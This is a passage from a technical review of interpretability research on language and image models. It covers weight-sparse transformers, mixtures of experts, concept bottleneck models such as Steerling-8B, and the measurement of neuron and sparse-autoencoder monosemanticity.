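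The two neurons and the two attention channels they feed have 41 connections in total. The circuit uses nine of them, so the other 32 could serve other purposes. When Gao and colleagues checked the circuit's nodes on the full range of training data, some represented only one concept but others did not. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other things, though much less than in ordinary models.

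One channel in another circuit represents how deeply a list is nested inside other lists, with a higher value for a deeper list. The circuit computes this value by averaging over the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute it and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The channel has a single clear meaning, but a test that only checks whether it is on or off would miss that meaning.

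Some sharing remains, which they suggest may be because a small amount of superposition is useful to the model, or because the models are still too narrow. The models' layers have thousands of units, while large sparse autoencoders have millions.

### Width, performance and computation

With the number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but raised the loss. Wider models had a better trade-off. When the model grew but the number of nonzero weights stayed the same, the loss fell and the circuits also shrank, since each neuron had fewer connections and there were more ways to place them. This agrees with what Kong and colleagues found when they added neurons to small networks without adding weights. But Gao and colleagues had trouble preserving readability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a very small number for a language model.

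Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this is due to hardware, because AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits for this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. If only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the fast circuits multiply every weight, 999 of every 1,000 multiplications are wasted. The slower circuits can skip the zeros, but Gao and colleagues found that this is faster only when fewer than about 1% of the weights are nonzero.

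Training adds further overhead. The method has to compute updates even for the zero weights, because any of them might become large enough to keep. The optimiser stores running averages for all of them, and many neurons die during training. Gao and colleagues expect better software and training methods to reduce this overhead, but not to eliminate the gap. Even a chip designed for scattered weights would need extra space for wiring to route each weight to the right place.

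The factor of 100 to 1,000 therefore comes mainly from using this method on current hardware, and doesn't measure how many more neurons a model needs to give each concept its own. It is still large enough that Gao and colleagues do not expect to train leading models this way.

To apply the method with less compute, they trained a small sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two models' activations. In one test, they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

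### Explaining individual weights

A neuron's role in one task may not be its only role. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore looked at single weights across all the text a model was trained to handle. They set one nonzero weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write as many as 100 short rules for when the weight matters. For example, one weight matters at the words "import" and "from" in Python code.

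To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. For a rule to count as good, this must recover at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss, and restoring the weight everywhere else must recover at most 25%. The rule may apply to no more than half of all tokens, which excludes rules such as "always". They then tested the best rule on ten text samples that had not been used to write or choose it. They used OpenAI's model, a small Pythia model, and two models trained on simple stories, one sparse and one ordinary.

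| Model | Weights explained on the original text | Weights reliably explained on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary story model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Almost all the apparent explanations for ordinary models failed on new text. The sparse models did far better, especially for weights with a large effect on predictions, about a quarter of which had a reliable rule. But most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that the great majority of weights in these models have an explanation, but they count the weights that are zero, which make up about 98 or 99% of the total and need no explanation.

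The true share of explainable weights may be higher, because the rules can refer only to the text of nearby tokens and so cannot express, for example, "this phrase is about a person". The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

A neuron with readable weights isn't necessarily monosemantic, since it could have one clear incoming weight for cats and another for cars. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron in OpenAI's model that responds mainly to numbers. It has nine nonzero incoming weights, and their rules separate numbers of one, two and three digits, among other cases. The neuron stands for one concept, "number", or for several if each input counts as its own concept, much like the "Einstein" latent that Leask and colleagues divided into parts.

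### Mixtures of experts

Weight-sparse models take a lot of computing time because chips cannot easily skip scattered zeros. A mixture of experts instead skips whole blocks of neurons, which chips can do efficiently. It divides a feedforward layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Many leading language models already use this design because it gives them more parameters for the same amount of computation.

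In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition because they use less computation per neuron. In an ordinary layer, every neuron uses computation on every token, even one for a concept that appears once in a million tokens. Sharing neurons between rare concepts avoids this waste. A model that runs only a sixteenth of its experts at a time can have 16 times as many neurons for about the same computation, so there is less benefit in making concepts share them. The extra neurons still take up memory, and the router has to send each token to the right experts.

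In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) compared small mixture-of-experts networks with an ordinary network thatilk had to compress and reconstruct 100 features. The ordinary network had 20 dimensions. The mixtures also had 20 in total, divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts, but used only four or five dimensions for each input. The mixtures represented fewer features per dimension than the ordinary network, and the number fell as the number of experts increased.

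The ordinary network still had a lower loss than the mixtures at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap narrowed with more experts. Less superposition came with worse performance in this comparison. But the prediction is about networks that use the same amount of computation, and the mixtures used only a fifth to a quarter as many dimensions per input as the ordinary network.

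Chaudhari and colleagues also ran a second set of experiments, with two or three features, that comes closer to a fair test. They added experts while keeping the active part of the network the same size. Average loss fell, and experts generally had less superposition, although training became less stable. These results support the prediction for very small networks.

They also describe how a mixture of experts could avoid superposition completely. If each input has at most a few active features, the model can have an expert for every possible combination and a router that chooses the right one. With 100 features, this takes 4,950 experts if two are active at a time and about 75 million if five are. The active part of the network stays small, but the number of experts soon becomes impractical.

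Chaudhari and colleagues use "more monosemantic" to mean less superposition. Features may still lie at an angle to the neurons, as in the rotated example of French text and computer code, so these experiments do not show that individual neurons stand for single features.

Other researchers have designed experts to be readable. Chaudhari and colleagues mention MONET, a "mixture of monosemantic experts", which greatly increases the number of experts so that people can edit a model's abilities through them. Another design, MoE-X, combines wide ReLU experts with routing that accounts for sparsity. Because these designs add other changes to sparse routing, they are less direct tests of whether ordinary sparse routing reduces superposition.

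### Are neurons in large mixtures more monosemantic?

Herbst, Wermter and Lee tested the prediction in full-size language models in *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026). They compared 12 models, some mixtures and some ordinary, on 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, computer code and natural language. For each concept, they trained simple classifiers that could use between 1 and 64 neurons and scored them by F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. If one neuron is enough to detect a concept, the concept is probably not spread over many.

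In the mixture-of-experts models, a classifier that used one neuron often did almost as well as one that used 64. Classifiers did worse on ordinary models, and the gap between the two kinds of model was largest when the classifier used one neuron. Mixture-of-experts models with sparser routing scored higher. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, scored lower than a Qwen3 model that runs about 6% of them.

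Having more neurons does not seem to explain the result. OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with seven billion parameters, did better than OLMo-7B, an ordinary model of about the same total size, while using about a seventh as many parameters on each token. But the two models come from separate training runs, so they may differ in more than their routing.

Herbst and colleagues' test probably made the mixtures' neurons look better because it included only tokens that the router had sent to the expert in question. If 90% of an expert's test tokens are LaTeX, a classifier that labels every token as LaTeX has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.95. The same classifier scores 0.67 on the balanced data used for ordinary models. Sparser routing may filter the tokens more strongly, so it could raise the score even if the neurons were no more selective.

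They also reported the best layer for each concept and, in mixtures, the best expert. This favours the mixtures because the best is chosen from many more classifiers, particularly if some experts receive few of the test tokens. A fairer test would count a neuron's activation as zero whenever the router skips its expert, and score the neuron on all tokens. It would also check whether the best neuron for one concept responds to others, because a neuron that detects LaTeX perfectly in one test could also respond to Korean.

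Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that some superposition probably remains within experts and perhaps between them. They suggest describing whole experts instead of neurons. A language model wrote a one-sentence label for each of several hundred experts, including an expert that closes brackets in LaTeX. Most labels helped another model identify text on which the expert was active. This may be a practical way to read such models, but an expert contains many neurons, and a good label for the expert doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning.

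### Experts with a single neuron

If each expert is a single neuron, the router selects neurons directly. Schug (2026) built language models this way in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*. A router scores a large pool of neurons and selects eight, and several such groups run in parallel. The largest models use less than 0.1% of their feedforward weights on any token.

The neurons have no activation function, so all the nonlinearity in the feedforward layer comes from selecting which neurons to use. Adding an activation function to a model with 1.2 billion parameters raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1. With the same computing budget, the design predicted text better than ordinary feedforward layers and was at least competitive with other mixtures.

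This shows that a model can have a very large pool of rarely active neurons without using more computation, which removes one reason for concepts to share neurons. Concepts may still share them, though, because the router chooses neurons in groups, and a single neuron may mean nothing by itself, as in Földiák's random codes.

Schug studied interpretability separately, in a four-layer model trained on children's stories, by comparing the combinations of neurons that the router chose. Combinations for characters' names were similar to one another and to those for pronouns. For the word "dog", the most similar combinations in the penultimate layer included ones for other animals. The combinations therefore carry meaning, but so would those in a distributed code. Finding out whether the neurons are monosemantic would require testing them one at a time, preferably in the larger models that showed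 the gain in efficiency.

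## Models made to predict through named concepts

Researchers can also choose the concepts first and then build a model that has to use them. In a concept bottleneck model, one network scores the input on each named concept, and a second predicts the answer from those scores alone. Early models of this kind recognised faces and animals, but they soon fell behind networks trained directly on the task. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a way to convert an ordinary network, by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match people's labels for that concept. Once trained, the model needs no labels for new inputs. A user can overwrite a unit's score, for example to record that an X-ray shows no bone spur, and see how the prediction changes.

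### What an incomplete list costs

Suppose a model must tell apart four equally common birds with two units, one for grey wings and one for a yellow beak.

| Bird | Grey wings | Yellow beak |
|---|---|---|
| Mockingbird | 1 | 0 |
| Blackbird | 0 | 1 |
| Western gull | 1 | 1 |
| California gull | 1 | 1 |

The two gulls get the same scores, so the second network cannot tell them apart. Accuracy cannot exceed 75%, however well both units detect their concepts. A third unit for pink legs, which western gulls have and California gulls lack, would remove the limit. An ordinary network could solve the task with two units, because those units would not have to stand for named concepts.

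Koh and colleagues tested the design on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. They also used it to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts such as bone spurs. A bottleneck model has one loss for wrong concepts and another for wrong answers, and they compared three ways of using them:

- Independent training: the two networks learn separately, and the second learns from the true concept labels.
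- Sequential training: the first network learns the concepts, and the second then learns from its scores.
- Joint training: both networks learn together and minimise task loss + λ · concept loss.

The table gives the share of birds they misidentified and the typical error in the X-ray grade, which has four levels.

| Model | Birds misidentified | X-ray error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |
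| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Ordinary network that also learns the concept labels | 16.2% | 0.425 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays. Radiologists use these concepts to assign the grade, so the list leaves out little that is relevant to the grade. The bottleneck models also needed far fewer X-rays to match an ordinary network's accuracy.

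On birds, the best bottleneck model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's. The network in the last row is a fairer comparison because it learns from the same concept labels but doesn't have to predict through the concepts. Its error was 3.7 points lower than the best bottleneck model's on birds and about the same on X-rays.

Errors in predicting the concepts may explain more of the gap on birds than missing concepts do. In the independent and sequential models, the first network got 3.4% of the attributes wrong, or about four of the 112 in a typical photograph. An ordinary network that misreads a wing can still use other evidence, but the second half of a bottleneck model receives only the predicted attributes.

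### Leakage through graded scores

If a model's units give graded scores, they can carry information missing from its short list of concepts. In the gull example, joint training could set the yellow-beak unit to 0.9 for western gulls and 0.7 for California gulls. Every concept would still be correct after rounding, but the second network could tell the gulls apart with a threshold at 0.8, raising accuracy from 75% to 100%. The beak unit would then also carry information about leg colour, an effect researchers call leakage.

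Joint training strongly favors leakage, because distorting the concept scores to carry extra information about the species can lower the total loss. Koh and colleagues weighted the concept loss by λ = 0.01 in their joint bird model. With the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, a score of 0.7 for a concept that is present gives a concept loss of 0.36, which adds only 0.0036 to the total after weighting. Guessing between two gull species adds 0.69 to the total.

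Leakage also spoils the edits the design is meant to allow. A user might notice that a California gull's beak is plainly yellow and raise the score for that concept from 0.7 to 1. The correction is accurate, but it makes the model predict a western gull.

Koh and colleagues' bird results are what one would expect if leakage occurred. The sequential and joint models both pass graded scores to the second network, but only the joint model made fewer species errors than the independent one, by about four percentage points. In joint training, the loss for wrong species can also change the concept scores. However, joint training may also have helped the first network predict the most useful attributes more accurately, and its concept error was slightly lower, at 3.1%. Leakage could therefore account for all, some or none of the gain.

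Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would block the kind of leakage in the gull example, but it would also discard the model's uncertainty, which is useful when a branch hides half the beak.

### Side channels

The usual remedy for an incomplete list of concepts is a side channel, a set of unlabelled units that the second network can read alongside the named ones. In the gull example, an unlabelled unit could learn leg colour, so the beak unit would no longer need to encode it. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes such hybrids as giving up some fidelity to gain capability.

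The same unit could also learn beak colour. If a user then set the named beak unit to zero, this other unit would still signal that the beak was yellow. This is why, as Koh and colleagues point out, a side channel makes it impossible to change one concept in isolation. Some designs therefore train the side channel to contain as little information as possible about the named concepts. The survey's example is CB-LLM, a language model with a bottleneck, which uses an adversarial network to help remove that information.

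Another remedy is to represent each concept by a vector instead of a single score. This recovers some accuracy, but a vector can carry more information that the named concepts don't cover, and a single unit no longer stands for each concept.

### Steerling-8B

The largest test of the idea is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). It is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens in blocks instead of writing strictly from left to right.

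The first step was to build a list of concepts long enough for general text. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and clustering reduced its 14 million distinct tags to a library of over 33,000 concepts. A smaller classifier then labelled the whole training corpus. To check whether people recognise the concepts, Madsen and colleagues showed annotators the words most typical of each of 100 concepts, without its name. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and mostly noise in 17%. They later compared names for the same word lists and rated the automatic names above those that other people had written. Even so, people may not recognise every named concept in the library from its use.

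The concept module sits between the last layer of the transformer and the output layer. The transformer produces a vector h of 4,096 numbers for each token. One part of the module scores 33,732 known concepts, and another scores 101,196 unknown ones, which have no labels and which the model learns for itself. Each concept has its own direction. The module multiplies each direction by its score and adds the results, which gives a known part k and an unknown part u. A residual ε makes up the difference:

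h = k + u + ε, where ε = h − k − u.

The output layer is linear, so the score of every possible next token splits exactly into the same three parts. If the word "goal" scores 5, for example, known concepts such as football might contribute 3, unknown concepts 1.5 and the residual 0.5. In the later stages of training, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts can be active for any token, few enough to inspect.

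Training adds three losses to the usual one. They reward the model for detecting the labelled concepts, making the unknown part reconstruct what the known part leaves out, and keeping the two parts statistically independent. The third loss addresses the side-channel problem by discouraging the unknown concepts from duplicating the known ones. Madsen and colleagues also randomly drop the residual during training so that the model relies on it less.

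### How much passes through the concepts

The residual makes this constraint much looser than Koh and colleagues' bottleneck. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes cutting the direct path from the transformer to the output, but the residual restores it. The three parts always add up to h, so in normal use the output layer receives exactly what it would receive without the module. Any loss of accuracy must come from how training shaped h.

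Madsen and colleagues measure the module's share of a prediction by adding the absolute sizes of the known and unknown contributions and dividing by the total for all three parts. In the "goal" example, the share is 4.5/5, or 90%. The table gives the averages for Steerling-8B.

| Stage of training | Known and unknown concepts | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| After further training on better data | 87.6% | 12.4% |
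| After training to follow instructions | 89.3% | 10.7% |

This measure combines known and unknown concepts, so it would be just as high if every prediction came from unknown ones. There are three times as many unknown concepts as known ones, and people can only try to interpret the unknown ones afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50 as new concepts that the model found. The measure can also be high when the concepts' contributions cancel out. If known concepts add 5 to a token's score, unknown concepts subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the measure gives the concepts a share of 91%, although the final score equals the residual's contribution.

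As a more direct test, Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, without the residual. Its loss was higher throughout training than that of the version with a residual. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the best of four endings to a passage, its accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a residual. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over chance, even though the model could still use the unknown concepts.

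Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports, however, that removing the residual from the finished eight-billion-parameter model had only a small effect on several tests. The smaller model's penalty may have been so large because its training run was short and its concept detectors were poor at first. It is hard to say how much of the penalty would remain after a longer run.

### Leakage in Steerling

Madsen and colleagues tried to prevent leakage by sometimes replacing the model's own concept scores with the true labels during training. This reduces how much the text-prediction loss can push other information into the scores. They tested two versions in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, gradually reducing the use of true labels to half the time in one and to zero in the other.

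They then took the tokens that each concept's direction makes most likely and had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how well these tokens fitted the concept's name. The average rating was about 3.7 when they kept using labels half the time and about 2.6 when they stopped. Both versions predicted text equally well, so a model's named units can come to match their names less closely without any loss of accuracy.

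The rating is only indirect evidence of leakage. The labels also give each direction a cleaner signal to learn from, so the directions might have been less well trained without them. And the drift is not inevitable. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B with true labels for a long period and then stopped using them, and its rating rose slightly from 3.73 to 3.77.

The reported concept-detection loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well. If passages have about eight labels each, as in the classifier's test data, a detector that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.0023. Guide Labs also reports 96.2% on another measure, which is more informative. It is roughly the chance that a concept gets a higher score where it is present than where it is absent.

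A forum post about *Steerling-8B* raises a different worry, that training concept scores to match labels could make a model look interpretable when the concepts don't cause its decisions. The design partly addresses this, because changing a concept's score while holding the residual fixed changes the output by exactly the amount the module predicts. (If the residual adjusts, the output stays the same, because the sum is always h.) But a concept's name may not describe everything its direction carries. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, the direction for "sports" also carries information about gender. The predicted change would still be correct, but explaining it only in terms of sports would be incomplete.

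### Does the cost grow with size?

Madsen and colleagues trained transformers of 10 million to 5 billion parameters with and without the concept module, in both diffusion and ordinary left-to-right versions. For each of these four families, they trained several sizes of model at each of four computing budgets and fitted curves to the results. In the table, the exponent describes how fast the best loss falls with more computation, and the floor is the estimated loss with unlimited parameters and data.

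| Family | Exponent, without module | With module | Floor, without module | With module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | −0.070 | 1.86 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 2.66 | 1.94 |

They conclude that the module shifts the exponents by a small, fixed amount and does not hurt performance more at larger scale. Taken literally, the fits are even more favourable to the module. For left-to-right models, ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 15% with the module and 13% without it. If this continued, models with the module would eventually have the lower loss.

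Madsen and colleagues themselves give a reason not to expect that. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest one and 4% in Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest models at a greater disadvantage, which makes the curve look steeper. When they extended the steep line for the diffusion models to Steerling-8B, it predicted a loss of 2.25, but the actual loss was 2.72. A curve with a floor gave a closer prediction of 2.61.

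The experiments suggest that the performance penalty shrinks, at least at first, as the module becomes a smaller part of the model. They don't establish how large the penalty is at eight billion parameters, because Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest budget tested, and the estimated floors are very uncertain.

The full-size model, Steerling-8B, averaged 51.6% on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Six models released by other organisations between 2023 and early 2025 averaged 57.8%, so Steerling-8B scored about 11% lower in relative terms, though the others had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. It beat Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, the two models closest to it in computation used. LLaDA 8B, the other diffusion model, scored 61.8%.

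The gap was wider after training to follow instructions. Steerling-8B then averaged 33.6% on six tests, and five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

None of these gaps measures how much performance is lost by using concepts, because the models differ in too many other ways. Madsen and colleagues found that they had used too little mathematics and code in pretraining and had masked too much of the text late in the run, which lowered scores on knowledge tests. An otherwise identical model without the module, trained on the same data with the same mistakes, would be a much better comparison.

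### What the constraint leaves free

Steerling-8B's concept labels apply only after the last layer. The neurons in the transformer's 32 layers have no labels and can share features, as in any other language model. Madsen and colleagues say their guarantee covers the contributions to an output, not individual neurons or attention heads. The neurons before the bottleneck in Koh and colleagues' models are also free to share features. Weight-sparse models, by contrast, restrict connections throughout the network.

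Even the module does not remove superposition in the sense used here, because its 33,732 known directions have to overlap in 4,096 dimensions. The 101,196 unknown directions are more crowded still, because the module confines them to 256 dimensions to save parameters. Madsen and colleagues write that the module does remove superposition, because each concept has its own direction.

The module adds a wide layer of dedicated units on top of a shared layer. It needs about 276 million weights to read all the known concepts from h and write their directions back, which is a small addition for a model of eight billion parameters. The new layer provides a readable summary of what the transformer has computed, but the computation itself is still as hard to read as before.

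### Splitting the last units of an image classifier

An image classifier can have a very simple final step and still be hard to interpret if the units that feed it are polysemantic. The Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model, or QPM, typically gives each class at most five units and sums their activations to get the class's score. Its designers choose the units and assign them to classes by solving an optimisation problem, then train the network further with these assignments fixed. There are fewer units than classes, so classes must share them.

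Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) found in *MonoQPM* that the shared units often respond to unrelated things. When they trained QPMs on a mixture of bird and car photographs, some units responded to both. If a unit assigned to a gull also responds to a type of car, every photograph of that car adds to the gull's score.

Their method, MonoQPM, splits such units without retraining the network. It works in three steps:

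1. Collect the images that activate a unit, and record which ReLU units inside the network are on for each.
2. Reduce these on/off patterns to one dimension and look for clusters. A statistical criterion, which penalises extra clusters, decides how many there are.
3. Treat each cluster as a separate concept, and assign each class to the concepts it shows instead of to the whole unit.

In the mixed dataset, this separated birds from cars perfectly in every unit that had responded to both, although the method received no information about which was which. The concepts have no names, so a person still has to look at the images and decide what each concept is.

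Norrenbrock and colleagues measured the benefit with conformal prediction, in which a model gives a set of possible classes that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. A model that is better at ruling out wrong classes needs smaller sets. On ImageNet, with a guaranteed rate of 88%, MonoQPM's sets were 66% as large as the original model's. In this case, giving concepts their own units made the model more useful because its final step could not filter out the interference from shared units. A network with a more flexible final step might gain less.

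Norrenbrock and colleagues also varied the number of concepts per unit, using a simpler method on the bird and car data. The sets were most efficient at about two concepts per unit, and further splitting made them worse.

### Must interpretable models be less accurate?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule, in a much-cited 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. One of her examples is a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences that predicts rearrest about as well as a proprietary scoring system used in American courts.

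She argues more generally that many models often fit the same data about equally well. If the set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes some that people can understand. Madsen and colleagues cite later work that found these sets are large in practice.

One reply is that her argument suits some kinds of data better than others, because a defendant's age and number of past offences are already meaningful concepts, while a pixel is not. Gao, Meng and colleagues write that models built to be transparent used to be too limited for complex language tasks. They are more optimistic about recent designs, though several of these rely on side channels for their accuracy.

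A second reply is that restricting a model can never improve the best loss it could reach on its training data. A constraint can still improve performance on new data by preventing overfitting, as may have happened when ResNet-18 was trained on noisy labels with its features kept non-negative.

Neither reply refutes Rudin's argument, but its conclusion is weaker than it may seem. It is likely that some understandable model is nearly as accurate as the best one, but the argument gives no reason to think that this model uses any particular list of concepts. If the list contains only wing and beak colour, for example, no search will find a model that can use it to tell the two gulls apart.

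## Finding single concepts in networks trained without the constraint

Researchers can train a network without the constraint and look for single concepts in it afterwards. This doesn't reduce the network's accuracy, but the search takes extra work and its results may not describe the network faithfully.

### Neurons that already stand for one concept

Gurnee and colleagues searched seven Pythia models for single-concept neurons using sparse probes, which are classifiers that read only a few neurons. The clearest cases were neurons for the type of text, such as French, Go code or patent documents. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, switching off one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% and hardly affected other text. In the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, switching off a French neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2%. The larger model may have other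 neurons for French, as in Wang and colleagues' similar experiment, so a neuron that stands for one concept may hold only a small part of what the network represents about it.

For short phrases such as "social security", the probes found many neurons that seemed to detect the phrase almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Three such neurons together can still identify the phrase. Suppose each responds with 1 to "social security" and to several other phrases, and "social security" is the only phrase they have in common. If no other phrase activates more than one of them, their sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer whose sum separated the phrase from almost all other text in this way.

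Phrases suit this arrangement because only one two-token phrase can end at a given token, so they never interfere by occurring together. Giving each phrase its own neuron would also be impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs.

Even the French neuron is hard to confirm as monosemantic. It also responds to French names in English text, which may or may not count as the same concept, and any sample of text could miss a second concept that is rare enough. Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of its activations in ordinary text. Most of the other activations were on section headings, which were rare in the test data.

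### Small circuits of ordinary neurons

Many researchers concluded from such results that neurons are the wrong units for tracing a language model's computations, and used the latents of sparse autoencoders instead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the comparison between neurons and these latents had been unfair to neurons.

One study examined how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". It ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb and kept the top ones as a circuit. The model should still prefer the right verb when every neuron outside the circuit is held at its average value, and should lose that preference when the neurons inside are held at their averages instead. A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons passed both tests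 almost perfectly. Circuits of autoencoder latents had to be about as large to do as well.

Earlier comparisons had used the output of the feedforward layer, where a matrix has already mixed the neurons' activations. That output has no privileged basis, and circuits built from its coordinates were about 100 times larger. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap.

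Neither test measures what the neurons do outside the task. A neuron that responds to both plural nouns and Korean text would still count as part of the agreement circuit, because the test sentences contain no Korean. The circuit is sparse in the sense that few neurons matter for one task, but a neuron is monosemantic only if everything that activates it fits one concept. If the model performed 10,000 tasks with 200 neurons each, the average neuron would take part in more than four tasks.

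Arora and colleagues' second example probably contains such a case. The model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, so it has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers found 257 neurons with a strong effect on the answer and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions fitted a step of the reasoning. One neuron in the group that promotes the answer "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'". Its role in this circuit is clear but has no obvious connection to that description.

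Some neurons had a consistent role. Changing the strength of a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions. But answering even one of these simple questions involved hundreds of neurons, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

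A sparse autoencoder tries to write the activations of a layer as a sum of a few directions from a long list. For activations h, it computes a reconstruction

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is the direction of one latent, b is a constant, and zᵢ is the latent's activation:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + cᵢ).

The encoder direction eᵢ and the bias cᵢ determine when the latent is active, and dᵢ determines what it adds to the reconstruction. The two directions can differ. In the earlier layer with French, poetry and cookery, the French latent could have dᵢ = (1, 0, 0) and eᵢ = (1, −0.75, 0.5625), which prevents an English recipe from producing a false reading of French. The encoder takes only one such reading per latent, so it cannot carry out the sparse optimisation that recovers features from the narrowest layers.

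In the standard design, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which favours explanations with few active latents. It includes the length of each direction because the autoencoder could otherwise shrink every activation and lengthen the directions to compensate. Newer designs such as TopK keep only the k largest activations instead of using a penalty.

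This loss does not measure whether a direction corresponds to a concept. Researchers hope the directions that allow the sparsest accurate reconstruction are the network's own features, but in most of the failures described below, they are not.

### Dictionary size and training

The original network doesn't grow, but the dictionaries for all its layers can together have more weights than the network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on single layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. Each dictionary has about 340 million weights and took about 12 hours to train on one GPU. Covering all 26 layers this way would take 8.8 billion weights, over three times as many as the model has, and about 13 days on the same GPU.

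Adding latents also has diminishing returns. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model at the time.

| Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens, so a few of the dead ones might stand for extremely rare concepts. They expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents. Korznikov and colleagues report only 0.1% dead latents in their much smaller dictionaries, though with a looser definition.

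### What the reconstruction leaves out

To find out how much of the relevant information a dictionary keeps, researchers put its reconstruction back into the model in place of the real activations and measure how well the model predicts text. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) defines the usual score, loss recovered, as

(loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction)/(loss with zeros − original loss),

where "zeros" means setting the whole layer to zero. A score of 100% means that the reconstruction does no harm.

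Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explained at least 65% of the activation variance, with fewer than 300 latents active per token. Recent dictionaries do better with fewer active latents. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B explained 77.6% of the variance with about 69 active latents and recovered 98.3% of the loss. Those for Qwen2.5-7B explained 86.8% of the variance and recovered 99.1% of the loss.

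These scores make the reconstructions look better than they are, because the baseline is a model with a whole layer set to zero, which may predict almost nothing. Suppose the original loss is 2 and setting the layer to zero raises it to 12. Recovering 98.3% of the increase then gives a loss of 2.17, 8.5% above the original. Training with only a quarter of the computation would raise the loss about as much, according to the exponent that Madsen and colleagues fitted for ordinary left-to-right models. The errors can also accumulate if reconstructions replace several layers at once.

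*ScopeSAE* (2026) is the only paper to report that a model predicted text better with reconstructed activations than with its own, for a score of 103%. This score is hard to compare with the others because the method uses the true next token as a target when it selects layers.

### Are the latents more monosemantic than neurons?

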